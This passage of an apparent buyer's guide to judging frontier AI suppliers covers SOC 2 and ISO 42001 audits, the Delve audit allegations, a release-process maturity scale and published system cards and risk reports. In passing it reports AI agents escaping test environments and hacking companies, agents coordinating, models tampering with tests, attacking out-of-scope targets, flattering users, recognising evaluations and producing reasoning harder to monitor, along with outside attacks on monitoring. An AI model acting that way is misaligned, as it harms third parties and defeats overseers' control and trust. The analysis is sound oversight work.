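A buyer should start with the scope, because even a perfect result doesn't help if it covers the wrong product. In April 2026, OpenAI's current SOC 2 report covered its API platform, through which customers' software reaches the models, and the Enterprise, Edu and Team versions of ChatGPT. It excluded ChatGPT Free and Plus. The report therefore gives a company no assurance about work its staff do on personal accounts. Anthropic's report covered its Claude APIs, web apps, audit logging and zero-retention endpoints, which are connections where Anthropic agrees not to keep a customer's data. Customers of Fable 5 had to accept 30-day retention, so a good result on those endpoints would not have helped them.

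The scope of a SOC 2 report includes the categories it covers. OpenAI's report covered security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, and Anthropic's categories included security and availability. OpenAI's report did not cover processing integrity, which includes accuracy, but adding that category would probably not help much with wrong answers from the model. An auditor tests accuracy against a specification, and nobody has written one for a general-purpose model.

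The buyer should next check the period the report covers. OpenAI's report covered 1 January to 30 June 2025, so it was nine months out of date by April 2026, and every GPT-6 model came out after that. Anthropic's covered a trailing twelve months. Suppliers often fill the gap after a period ends with a bridge letter, in which management states that nothing important has changed. No auditor tests that statement. A buyer in December 2026 should ask for the newest report and compare its end date with the release date of the model on offer.

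The auditor's opinion is worth reading only after that. An unqualified opinion means the auditor found the description fair and the controls adequate in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the auditor found the same, except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the problems are too serious and widespread to be treated as an exception. A disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion.

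Even an unqualified opinion can come with failed tests, known as exceptions, if other controls made up for them. The buyer should read each exception and compare it with the previous year's. If a supplier was slow to remove former employees' access in 2025, and the auditor found the same fault in 2026, the supplier is recording its problems without correcting them. This is useful evidence about how mature the supplier's processes are, though it concerns account administration rather than the supplier's models.

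The exclusions come last: subcontractors, the customer's own duties and any control the auditor couldn't test because nothing triggered it. A buyer that uses Claude or GPT through a cloud company also needs the cloud company's report, because the supplier's report may not cover the cloud company's machines. Google sells Gemini through a cloud business whose reports cover a long list of services, so the buyer has to check that the list includes the particular Gemini product.

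### A clean report and a bad release

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits over the chatbot Grok. The defendants are SpaceX; X Corp., which runs the social network X; and the firms, formerly xAI, that built Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their products were safe and their safeguards effective, while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). A non-profit estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, though it did not assess consent.

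Whether or not the companies had commissioned a SOC 2 report, an auditor examining Grok's controls during those 11 days could have found the access controls working perfectly, since nobody needed to break in to make such images. Availability would have been fine as long as Grok kept answering. For processing integrity, the auditor could have noted that users asked for images and got them. Confidentiality would hardly have applied if the photographs were already public.

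Privacy comes closest, because a picture of a recognisable person can be personal information. But an auditor judges privacy largely by the company's own notices and commitments, which may barely cover pictures that users upload of other people. An auditor willing to argue the point might still have raised an exception, but it would be unwise to count on that.

The security criteria also cover system changes. An auditor would look for a record that someone with authority had tested and approved the image feature before launch. This is the closest a SOC 2 examination comes to a release gate, but the auditor checks only that the company followed its own procedure. That procedure might involve just an afternoon of tests, none using a photograph of a real person.

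Robinson writes that Virginia's single claim rests on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also challenges some of the companies' design choices. Public promises about safety are therefore central to both cases. But an auditor examines the commitments covered by the system description, which may leave out a promise made on a product page. A buyer can ask which of a supplier's safety promises the auditor tested, though for most suppliers the answer will probably be none.

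### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. It is related to ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for information security. Unlike SOC 2, both lead to a certificate.

A company that wants the certificate first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. It then writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and considers their effects on people and society. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality, testing and information for users. The company decides which controls it needs and gives its reasons in a statement of applicability. It must also run internal audits, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An outside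 certification body audits all this, issues a certificate for three years and returns each year for a smaller check.

These requirements are sensible and overlap a good deal with process maturity. A supplier that had nobody responsible for AI risk, or that never followed up its own findings, should fail. But each supplier sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard has no maximum rate of deception or tampering, and no list of abilities that would keep a model off the market. Two suppliers could both be certified even if one refused to release a model that tampers with computer systems in 1% of tests and the other accepted a rate of 20% and recorded its reasons.

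Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and disclosed its flawed computer-use exercises twenty months later. The disclosure doesn't contradict the certificate. The standard requires a company to have a process for finding and correcting such faults, which Anthropic evidently had, but it doesn't require the company to find them before they shape a model it is about to sell.

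Scope matters as much for an ISO certificate as for a SOC 2 report. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering four services, including Bedrock, where customers can use Claude. The certificate applied to how Amazon managed Bedrock, not to how Anthropic trained the model. A certificate also contains less detail than a SOC 2 report. It is usually a page or two long and doesn't list tests or exceptions. The buyer should ask for the statement of applicability and, if the supplier will share it, a summary of the last audit's findings.

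### The Delve affair

All of this assumes that an auditor did the work. *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), an anonymous post, alleges that no auditor did so for hundreds of customers of Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. The writer, who claims to work for a former customer, accuses Delve of supplying fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and of writing the auditors' conclusions itself for audit firms to sign.

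The numbers come from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to clients' reports. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports deepdelver counted, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices. The resulting figure of 99.8% is the share of reports with that sentence, not a measure of how similar the reports were. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492.

Delve denies the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says that it issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that its ready-made minutes and policies are only starting points for customers to edit. It also says that companies using the same standard controls will naturally have similar wording in their reports.

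That answer is reasonable for the shared sentences, which come from the part of a report that describes the company, but less so for the test results. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2, and according to deepdelver all 259 had the same conclusions on four controls. In each, for example, the auditor supposedly could not test the control on changes to key staff because there had been no significant changes. Even if each company had a 95% chance of having no such change during its audit period, the chance that all 259 had none, assuming independence, is 0.95^259, or about two in a million.

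Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as drafts, and the wording could have been an innocent placeholder that auditors replaced after doing their tests. But deepdelver alleges that audit firms signed the template unchanged. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would largely settle the matter.

Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, later blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign by someone who bought the product under false pretences. But in the same post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he also admitted that Delve grew quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. The company offered customers free repeat audits, dropped some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation involved in the auditors' work. Hills reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it while the allegations were still in dispute.

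A buyer with only one report could not have known that 258 others had the same results, but it might have noticed something odd in its own. According to deepdelver, all 259 reports listed cyber insurance as a control and concluded that the auditor could not test it because no incidents had occurred. An auditor can confirm that a company has insurance by checking the policy, whether or not there has been an incident. The post also claims that many large customers never opened the report and only recorded that they had received one.

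Large suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose from a worthless audit than a young company that needs a report to close its first big sale. The risk of such an audit is probably greater with small companies that build products on a supplier's model. In either case, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor.

### The AICPA's response

The AICPA was worried about hasty SOC 2 work before the post about Delve appeared. On 1 February 2026, its journal published an article on promises of "fast and easy" reports. The AICPA relies mainly on peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm check samples of its work. AICPA members in public practice in the United States must generally work in firms enrolled in an approved monitoring programme, according to the AICPA's *See common peer review deficiencies from SOC 1® and SOC 2® engagements* (2019).

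In May 2026, the AICPA warned peer reviewers that reading the file of a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers should ask how the audit firm uses outside software platforms and whether its timetables are realistic. If something looks wrong, they should select several engagements, often about five, from different partners, and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not adapt its work to each client. A reviewer can judge such engagements "nonconforming", which may lead to a deficiency in the firm's peer review and to compulsory follow-up.

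Comparing reports is the right way to check for copied work, because the copying can't be seen in a single report. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming peer reviews early, and experts continue to re-examine some reviewers' conclusions. But peer review takes place after the audit and judges the audit firm, so a buyer may have relied on a poor report for a year or more before anyone objects. The buyer can immediately ask for the audit firm's latest peer review result, and ask the supplier how many days the auditor spent on the work.

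The AICPA is also rewriting the criteria. On 28 October 2026, it proposed an update to the trust services criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists the additions on AI:

- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- manipulation of prompts and poisoning of data
- management of training data
- disclosure that a system's output comes from AI
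- risks from automated decisions

Some of these would bring an auditor much closer to the questions buyers of frontier models have. For instance, an examination of training data might include the exercises a supplier uses to tune its models. But the additions are "points of focus", considerations that help an auditor apply a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls need not address every one, as long as they materially meet the criterion. The last revision, in 2022, also changed the points of focus but not the criteria, according to EY (2022). A supplier with little evidence of model monitoring could therefore get a clean opinion under the new text if its auditor accepted that other controls were enough.

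On 17 November, CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported a companion proposal on how companies describe their systems. This could matter as much to buyers as the points on AI, because the auditor doesn't test anything the supplier leaves out of the description. The AICPA is also piloting a certification for AI systems and agents, and Journal of Accountancy expects its full launch in early 2027.

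If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. A report covering all of 2028 would reach buyers in 2029. The AICPA would let companies adopt the criteria early, so a buyer negotiating in 2027 can ask a supplier to do so and to have its auditor list which AI points of focus the tests covered.

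## What does a mature development and release process look like?

SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates reveal little about how a supplier decides that a model is ready, so buyers need their own scale. A workable one divides the supplier's work into eight areas and scores each from 1 to 4. At level 1, staff improvise. At level 2, the supplier has a written procedure. At level 3, staff follow it and keep records. At level 4, the supplier measures the results and corrects the procedure. These levels condense the five in the Capability Maturity Model.

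The scale is a working proposal. Nobody has tested whether suppliers that score well on it release safer models, and two careful buyers could easily disagree by a level. Most of the areas come from three works. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists minimum steps for developers, including risk thresholds, adversarial testing and a go/no-go decision at each major stage. METR's comparison of frontier safety frameworks shows what companies already promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turns risk management from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries into criteria for AI companies. The rows on changes after release and on incidents are based more on particular failures, and most of level 4 is extrapolated from the maturity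 model.

| Area | Level 1: improvised | Level 2: written down | Level 3: followed, with records | Level 4: measured and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Staff decide what is too risky after seeing the results | A policy names thresholds, often in vague words | Dated records show that staff set measurable thresholds before testing | The supplier compares old thresholds with later incidents and moves the ones it set badly |
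| Evaluation of the version that ships | Staff test whichever version is to hand | A rule requires tests of the release candidate with its safeguards on | Version numbers in the test records match the product on sale | The supplier retests on a schedule, tracks what its tests missed and adds new ones |
| Release gates | The launch date decides when testing ends | A policy names the conditions and the person who decides | Every recent release has a signed decision, with objections and exceptions | The supplier counts delays, overrides and faults found after launch, and adjusts the gate |
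| Safeguard testing | The builders try a few attacks on their own work | A policy calls for testers from outside the team | Separate testers have written reports, with fixes and retests | The supplier tracks how often attacks succeed and sets a limit for release |
| Changes after release | Staff alter models and filters without telling customers | A policy separates major from minor changes and sets notice periods | A log links each change to its tests, approval and customer notice | The supplier counts the changes it had to reverse and tightens the checks that missed them |
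| Internal deployment | Staff use a new model as soon as it runs | Rules limit access and call for monitoring | Records show tests before wide internal use, and the response to each alert | The supplier stages misbehaviour to see whether its monitoring catches it |
| Learning from incidents | Staff fix the fault and move on | A procedure defines an incident and names a reviewer | Written reviews give causes, and each fix has an owner and a date | The supplier checks months later whether the fault has come back |
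| Independent challenge | Objectors have to persuade the launch team | The supplier has an audit charter, a reporting channel and a ban on retaliation | The buyer can see audit findings, and objections with the replies | The board follows overdue findings, and the supplier can name decisions that changed |

Each area needs its own score, because a supplier with excellent incident reviews could get a good average despite having no release gate. A supplier earns a level only if it also meets all the levels below it. The trustworthiness of the evidence for each score needs a separate grade.

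### Tests and safeguards before release

Staff who set a limit after seeing the results can talk themselves into a convenient one. A numerical limit is also easier to enforce. OpenAI's framework sets one for AI that speeds up AI development: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Few companies are this specific. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of twelve companies 10% or less for numerical thresholds, because a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" doesn't specify how much uplift counts. The European Union's code of practice, which METR quotes, also asks for at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. Without one, a model could reach every tier its supplier had defined, leaving none to trigger stronger safeguards.

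Most thresholds in the frameworks concern catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A bank is more likely to suffer from a model that deletes files or falsely reports that work is finished, so it should ask whether the supplier sets thresholds for those failures too.

A supplier may test several versions of a model and then release a different one, so the buyer needs test results whose version numbers match the released model. The buyer also needs tests of the whole product, including any older model that handles some requests. Models also gain abilities after release, as people find better tools and prompts for them. Partly for this reason, Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to do so every three months or when performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies that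 Stelling and colleagues studied do not commit to a regular schedule.

People who build a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind while building it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. All four suppliers had presumably tested their own safeguards, but under identical conditions the safeguards on two models held and those on the other two failed for under $300 each.

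No framework in the study by Stelling and colleagues sets a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as an attack success rate below 1%. None guarantees that outside evaluators can write up their findings without interference. When a supplier mentions outside testing, the buyer should therefore ask who paid for it and who could edit the report.

### Release gates, from level 1 to level 4

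Suppose a supplier plans six weeks of testing before a launch on 1 June, and training overruns by four weeks. If the launch date is fixed, the testers get two weeks. They will probably run the quick automated tests and drop the slow ones, such as very long tasks or trials by outsiders. The supplier then takes more risk without anyone having decided to. In a mature process with a working gate, either the testers keep their six weeks and the launch moves to 29 June, or an executive deliberately cuts the testing short and signs a record that gives the reason.

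At level 1, a buyer who asks about the release gate will see a launch calendar and perhaps a folder of test results that nobody had to act on.

At level 2, the buyer will see a policy, which most large suppliers have. Stelling and colleagues found that rules for go/no-go decisions were the best-developed part of the companies' decision-making, with ten of twelve scoring at least 50%. The companies did worse on planning for inadequate safeguards. None scored above 50% for a policy of halting development, and xAI, for instance, wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. The policy should also show who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them.

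At level 3, the buyer will see records of decisions. A useful record names the model version, the thresholds, the test results, the safeguards, anyone who objected and the person who decided. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers also write down the options they considered and the reasons for their choice. A supplier could show only its best record, so the buyer should ask for the records of every major release in the past year or two, including at least one that went badly.

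At level 4, the supplier can say how many planned releases its gate delayed, how often managers overrode the gate, and how many serious faults customers found in models that had passed. It can also point to a condition it added to the gate because of such a fault.

OpenAI's Astra is a public example of a gate that slowed a model down. In August 2026, after internal tests, the company announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a "critical" capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm, and the company must have safeguards against it even during development. OpenAI therefore slowed the work and expanded its testing and security before any release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that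 the company paused some of the work but still intended to release the model, and that this may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

In this case, OpenAI published a threshold before the test, got an uncertain result, and treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution, as a mature process should. OpenAI's framework promises to halt development at the critical threshold. The company only slowed it, but its tests had failed to rule out the critical ability, which is different from finding it. The public account leaves out who made the decision and whether anyone disagreed. It also gives no planned release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. A buyer should ask OpenAI which test results or new safeguards it required before it would release the model. On the public evidence, OpenAI's release gate is at level 2, though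 this one decision looks like level 3.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with weights that anyone could download, a week before its publicly known launch date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the team needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a delay is easier to justify here than for a model that runs on the company's own servers.

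The postponement of GPT-5.6 from June to July 2026 is weak evidence about OpenAI's release gate, because US officials were reviewing the model's security risks at the time, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

A lack of delays is harder to interpret. After OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work on 18 August, Anthropic's position was that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may well be true, but a supplier whose gates never stop any work could give the same answer. Anthropic's gate records would help a buyer tell which is the case.

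### An update that should have waited

Gates matter for updates as well as new models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If a company used a model with this fault to answer complaints, the model could agree that customers were owed refunds when they weren't.

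OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* gives an unusually frank account of how this happened. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive results and released it. Although staff had discussed sycophancy for a while, the company had no pre-deployment test for it.

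OpenAI then changed its rules. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, problems such as excessive agreeableness or invented facts would be enough to block an update, and interested users could try new versions early. These changes are sensible, but the announcement alone is evidence only for level 2. OpenAI would reach level 3 by showing an update it had held back for such a problem, and level 4 by showing sycophancy results for each update since.

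The buyer should also ask whether the fixes address the causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects further explanations from OpenAI staff. One blamed a system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request, and another thought the company had used customer feedback with too little nuance. All of these may have contributed. If so, a new test for sycophancy addresses only part of the problem.

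### Inside the company

An unfinished model can harm people other than customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before the attack, and that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. A gate just before public release would have come too late in these cases, so a mature supplier also needs one before internal use.

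Few suppliers disclose much about this stage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and that OpenAI finished this testing only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI deserves some credit for answering, but its answer would keep it below level 3 in the table.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stricter arrangement. The draft would put internal deployment on a network with no outside connections, run only approved and signed code next to the most sensitive models, and require two people to authorise critical operations. It is meant to resist the best-resourced governments by 2028 or 2029, and it doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at misbehaving models. A buyer couldn't reasonably demand all this today, but can easily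 ask which internal models can reach the internet and who approved that.

Independent challenge means that someone whose success doesn't depend on the launch can examine the decision and object. Internal auditors usually do this in a bank. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, 0% for internal audit. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but that person also approves training and release decisions, so it is unclear whether the role is to make decisions or to challenge them. In the framework they scored, Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures, which would not establish whether the procedures work.

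Staff often know about a problem before any auditor does. In the same framework, Anthropic promised staff anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that even the leading companies' policies barely describe how the company will investigate a report. They also criticised Meta, whose policy scored reasonably well, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A buyer can ask how many safety reports the supplier received in the past year and how long it took to resolve them, and can request an example of one that changed a decision. A large supplier that has received no reports should worry the buyer more than one that has received twenty.

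### How outsiders have scored suppliers

Stelling and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to score what suppliers promise. They scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it treats in an exemplary way. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be, then gave equal weight to four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

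The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A fairer comparison may be their "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. Suppliers could therefore improve a great deal by borrowing from one another's frameworks. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%.

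The companies did worst at looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, where nine scored 0% and none scored above 10%. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. The median score was 6% for measures against a model that escapes its developers' control and 0% for having an executive in charge of risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly but in less detail. Its July 2026 Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts graded the domains they knew about, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A+ is 4.3. Five companies appear in both assessments.

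| Company | Written framework, according to Stelling and colleagues | Wider practice, according to the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 |

Both studies put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, but they differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta's framework gives more detail on how a disaster might unfold and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's testing and research raise its score in the Index. The agreement on Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which produced the other study. Small differences also mean little, since the Index gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

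A buyer should look at the domain grades before the overall one. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which has no obvious bearing on whether the company tested the version on sale. The domains for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance match the eight areas most closely. Averaging only those three grades leaves the top four companies in the same order but moves xAI from seventh to fifth.

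Both assessments mainly grade what companies have written or made public. A supplier that publishes bad test results still gains marks for openness in the Index. A supplier can also gain marks from Stelling and colleagues by writing better policies, without any change in what its engineers do. A company with careful engineers might do poorly in both if its lawyers are nervous about what it writes down or publishes. xAI scored 75% for its written promises to protect staff who report concerns, but the Index gave it an F for governance. It also released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results. G42, an Emirati company, came third for its framework, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write that framework, and a company further from the frontier may also find ambitious promises easier to make.

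The Index does include some evidence of results, such as safety benchmarks and reported incidents, but eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the Index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production. Buyers will probably find the reasons for the scores more useful than the scores themselves. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement for every score, so a buyer can find a supplier's zeros and ask what the company does in practice.

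### Does a fixed process slow safety work down?

Some people in the field think that a mature process, in this sense, would make safety worse. Researchers discover new kinds of misbehaviour every few months, and a test from January may be useless by June. Staff who must complete last year's tests and forms have less time to invent better ones. Stelling and colleagues report the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, presumably because staff who know that a certain finding will stop the project have a reason not to find it. A supplier that holds itself to fixed limits may also lose ground commercially to a rival that does not.

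A supplier can keep the same decision process while its tests change. It can replace half its tests in a week and still record who approved the replacement, set the new limits before seeing the results and name someone who can stop the release. Level 4 requires the supplier to keep changing its procedures. Improvising also creates work later, as when OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update and then investigate how the update had passed its checks.

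When a supplier changes its safety framework, the buyer should check whether it published its reasons, so that outsiders can challenge them. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes. In February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished their scoring, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published its reasons at length.

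Weakening a safety pledge can do harm even when the supplier publishes its reasons. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. If every supplier may relax its limits when a rival does, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

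The objection is therefore right about the content of tests and mostly wrong about records and authority. It is hardest to answer on pauses, because a supplier that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Buyers add to that pressure when their procurement teams give points for the newest model and none for a supplier's willingness to delay one, because this rewards suppliers for sticking to a fixed launch date.

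## What do suppliers already publish, and who checks it?

A buyer can start scoring a supplier on the eight areas before signing a confidentiality agreement. The leading suppliers publish frontier safety frameworks and system cards. Every few months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report arguing that its models, including unreleased ones, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outside evaluators such as METR publish some of their findings.

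Each claim in these documents needs an evidence grade as well as a maturity level. A supplier's unsupported statement gets a D, a document the buyer has inspected gets a C, records that someone has tested get a B, and independent verification over a period gets an A. A published framework therefore gets a C as evidence that the supplier has a policy, but only a D as evidence that its staff follow it.

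### Risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses misalignment at length, meaning a model that pursues ends its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides its argument into claims that critics can challenge separately. These include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model before it did catastrophic harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. It had the assessment reviewed by Claude, but a review by Anthropic's own model is hardly independent.

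The report is useful on internal deployment, where suppliers usually disclose little. It covers "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which Anthropic does not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it could have withheld.

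A buyer should compare the wording of each threshold with the previous report's. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, and Anthropic lists it near the front of the report. But a buyer who reads only that the models are below the threshold will not know that Anthropic changed it.

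The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web noted that the trust had not asked for one.

### Two system cards compared

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra are recent enough to compare, and both include more unfavorable findings than marketing material would.

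| Point | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | One model in two configurations; the alignment tests focus on the model more than on the Claude app or coding tool | Astra, including at its maximum reasoning setting; OpenAI added two smaller GPT-6 models to the card later |
| Time for testing | Twelve weeks separate this card from the one for Fable 5 | Apollo Research named its short testing window as a limit on its findings |
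| Outside testers' access | An external tester ran thousands of trials in a sandbox | Apollo read the model's written reasoning; the UK AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises |
| Failures reported | Serious tampering in about 20% of runs of a login-wall test; a quotation the user never wrote; flawed training exercises | 34 serious results in 54,218 replayed staff tasks; attacks on out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs; reasoning that is harder to monitor |
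| Reason for release | Extra safeguards on Fable for general use; Mythos only for vetted customers | Better behaviour in tests, despite the weaker monitoring |

The failure rates do not show which model is safer, because Anthropic built its login-wall test to provoke a fault it had already found in training, while OpenAI replayed ordinary work. A supplier that looks harder for faults will publish higher failure rates, so a buyer who ranks suppliers by those rates will favor the less careful one.

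A buyer can check whether a card identifies the version on sale, and should save a dated copy because the card may change. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 two days after publishing it. Charts in three sections had been labeled Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic had also reported that Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at maximum effort, but its best result came at the lower "high" setting. A customer who relied on the first version might have paid for extra effort because of this clerical mistake.

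Testing time is harder to work out from public documents. The twelve weeks between Anthropic's cards had to cover both training and testing, which may have overlapped. The buyer needs to know how many working days each outside tester had with the version that shipped.

METR had limited time to test a pre-release snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, according to *METR*, a page in an online digest of that model's card. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, and Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. If the two models were equally good and each insight were an independent trial, Mythos Preview would still lead by two or more about one time in six. METR's remarks on the model's overconfident conclusions are probably more useful to a buyer than the score.

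Outside testing of the leading models is fairly common. METR's *Updates* list evaluations before deployment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR staff have also spent three weeks attacking each company's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities both times. A colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, took part in the work at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evidence for the vulnerabilities gets a B because it comes from testing, while the evidence for the repairs gets a D because it is only OpenAI's statement.

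Suppliers often justify a release by comparing the new model with an older one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Existing customers can infer that the new model is probably no worse than the one they have already accepted. But each model can be slightly worse than the last and still count as similar, so a buyer should also ask for a fixed limit on misaligned behaviour. The comparison also leaves out the new model's capabilities, and a more capable model that misbehaves equally often can do more damage each time.

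### What the law makes public

Publication used to be voluntary. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Suppliers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

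| Law | What becomes public | What goes only to the authorities | Are false statements punishable? |
|---|---|---|---|
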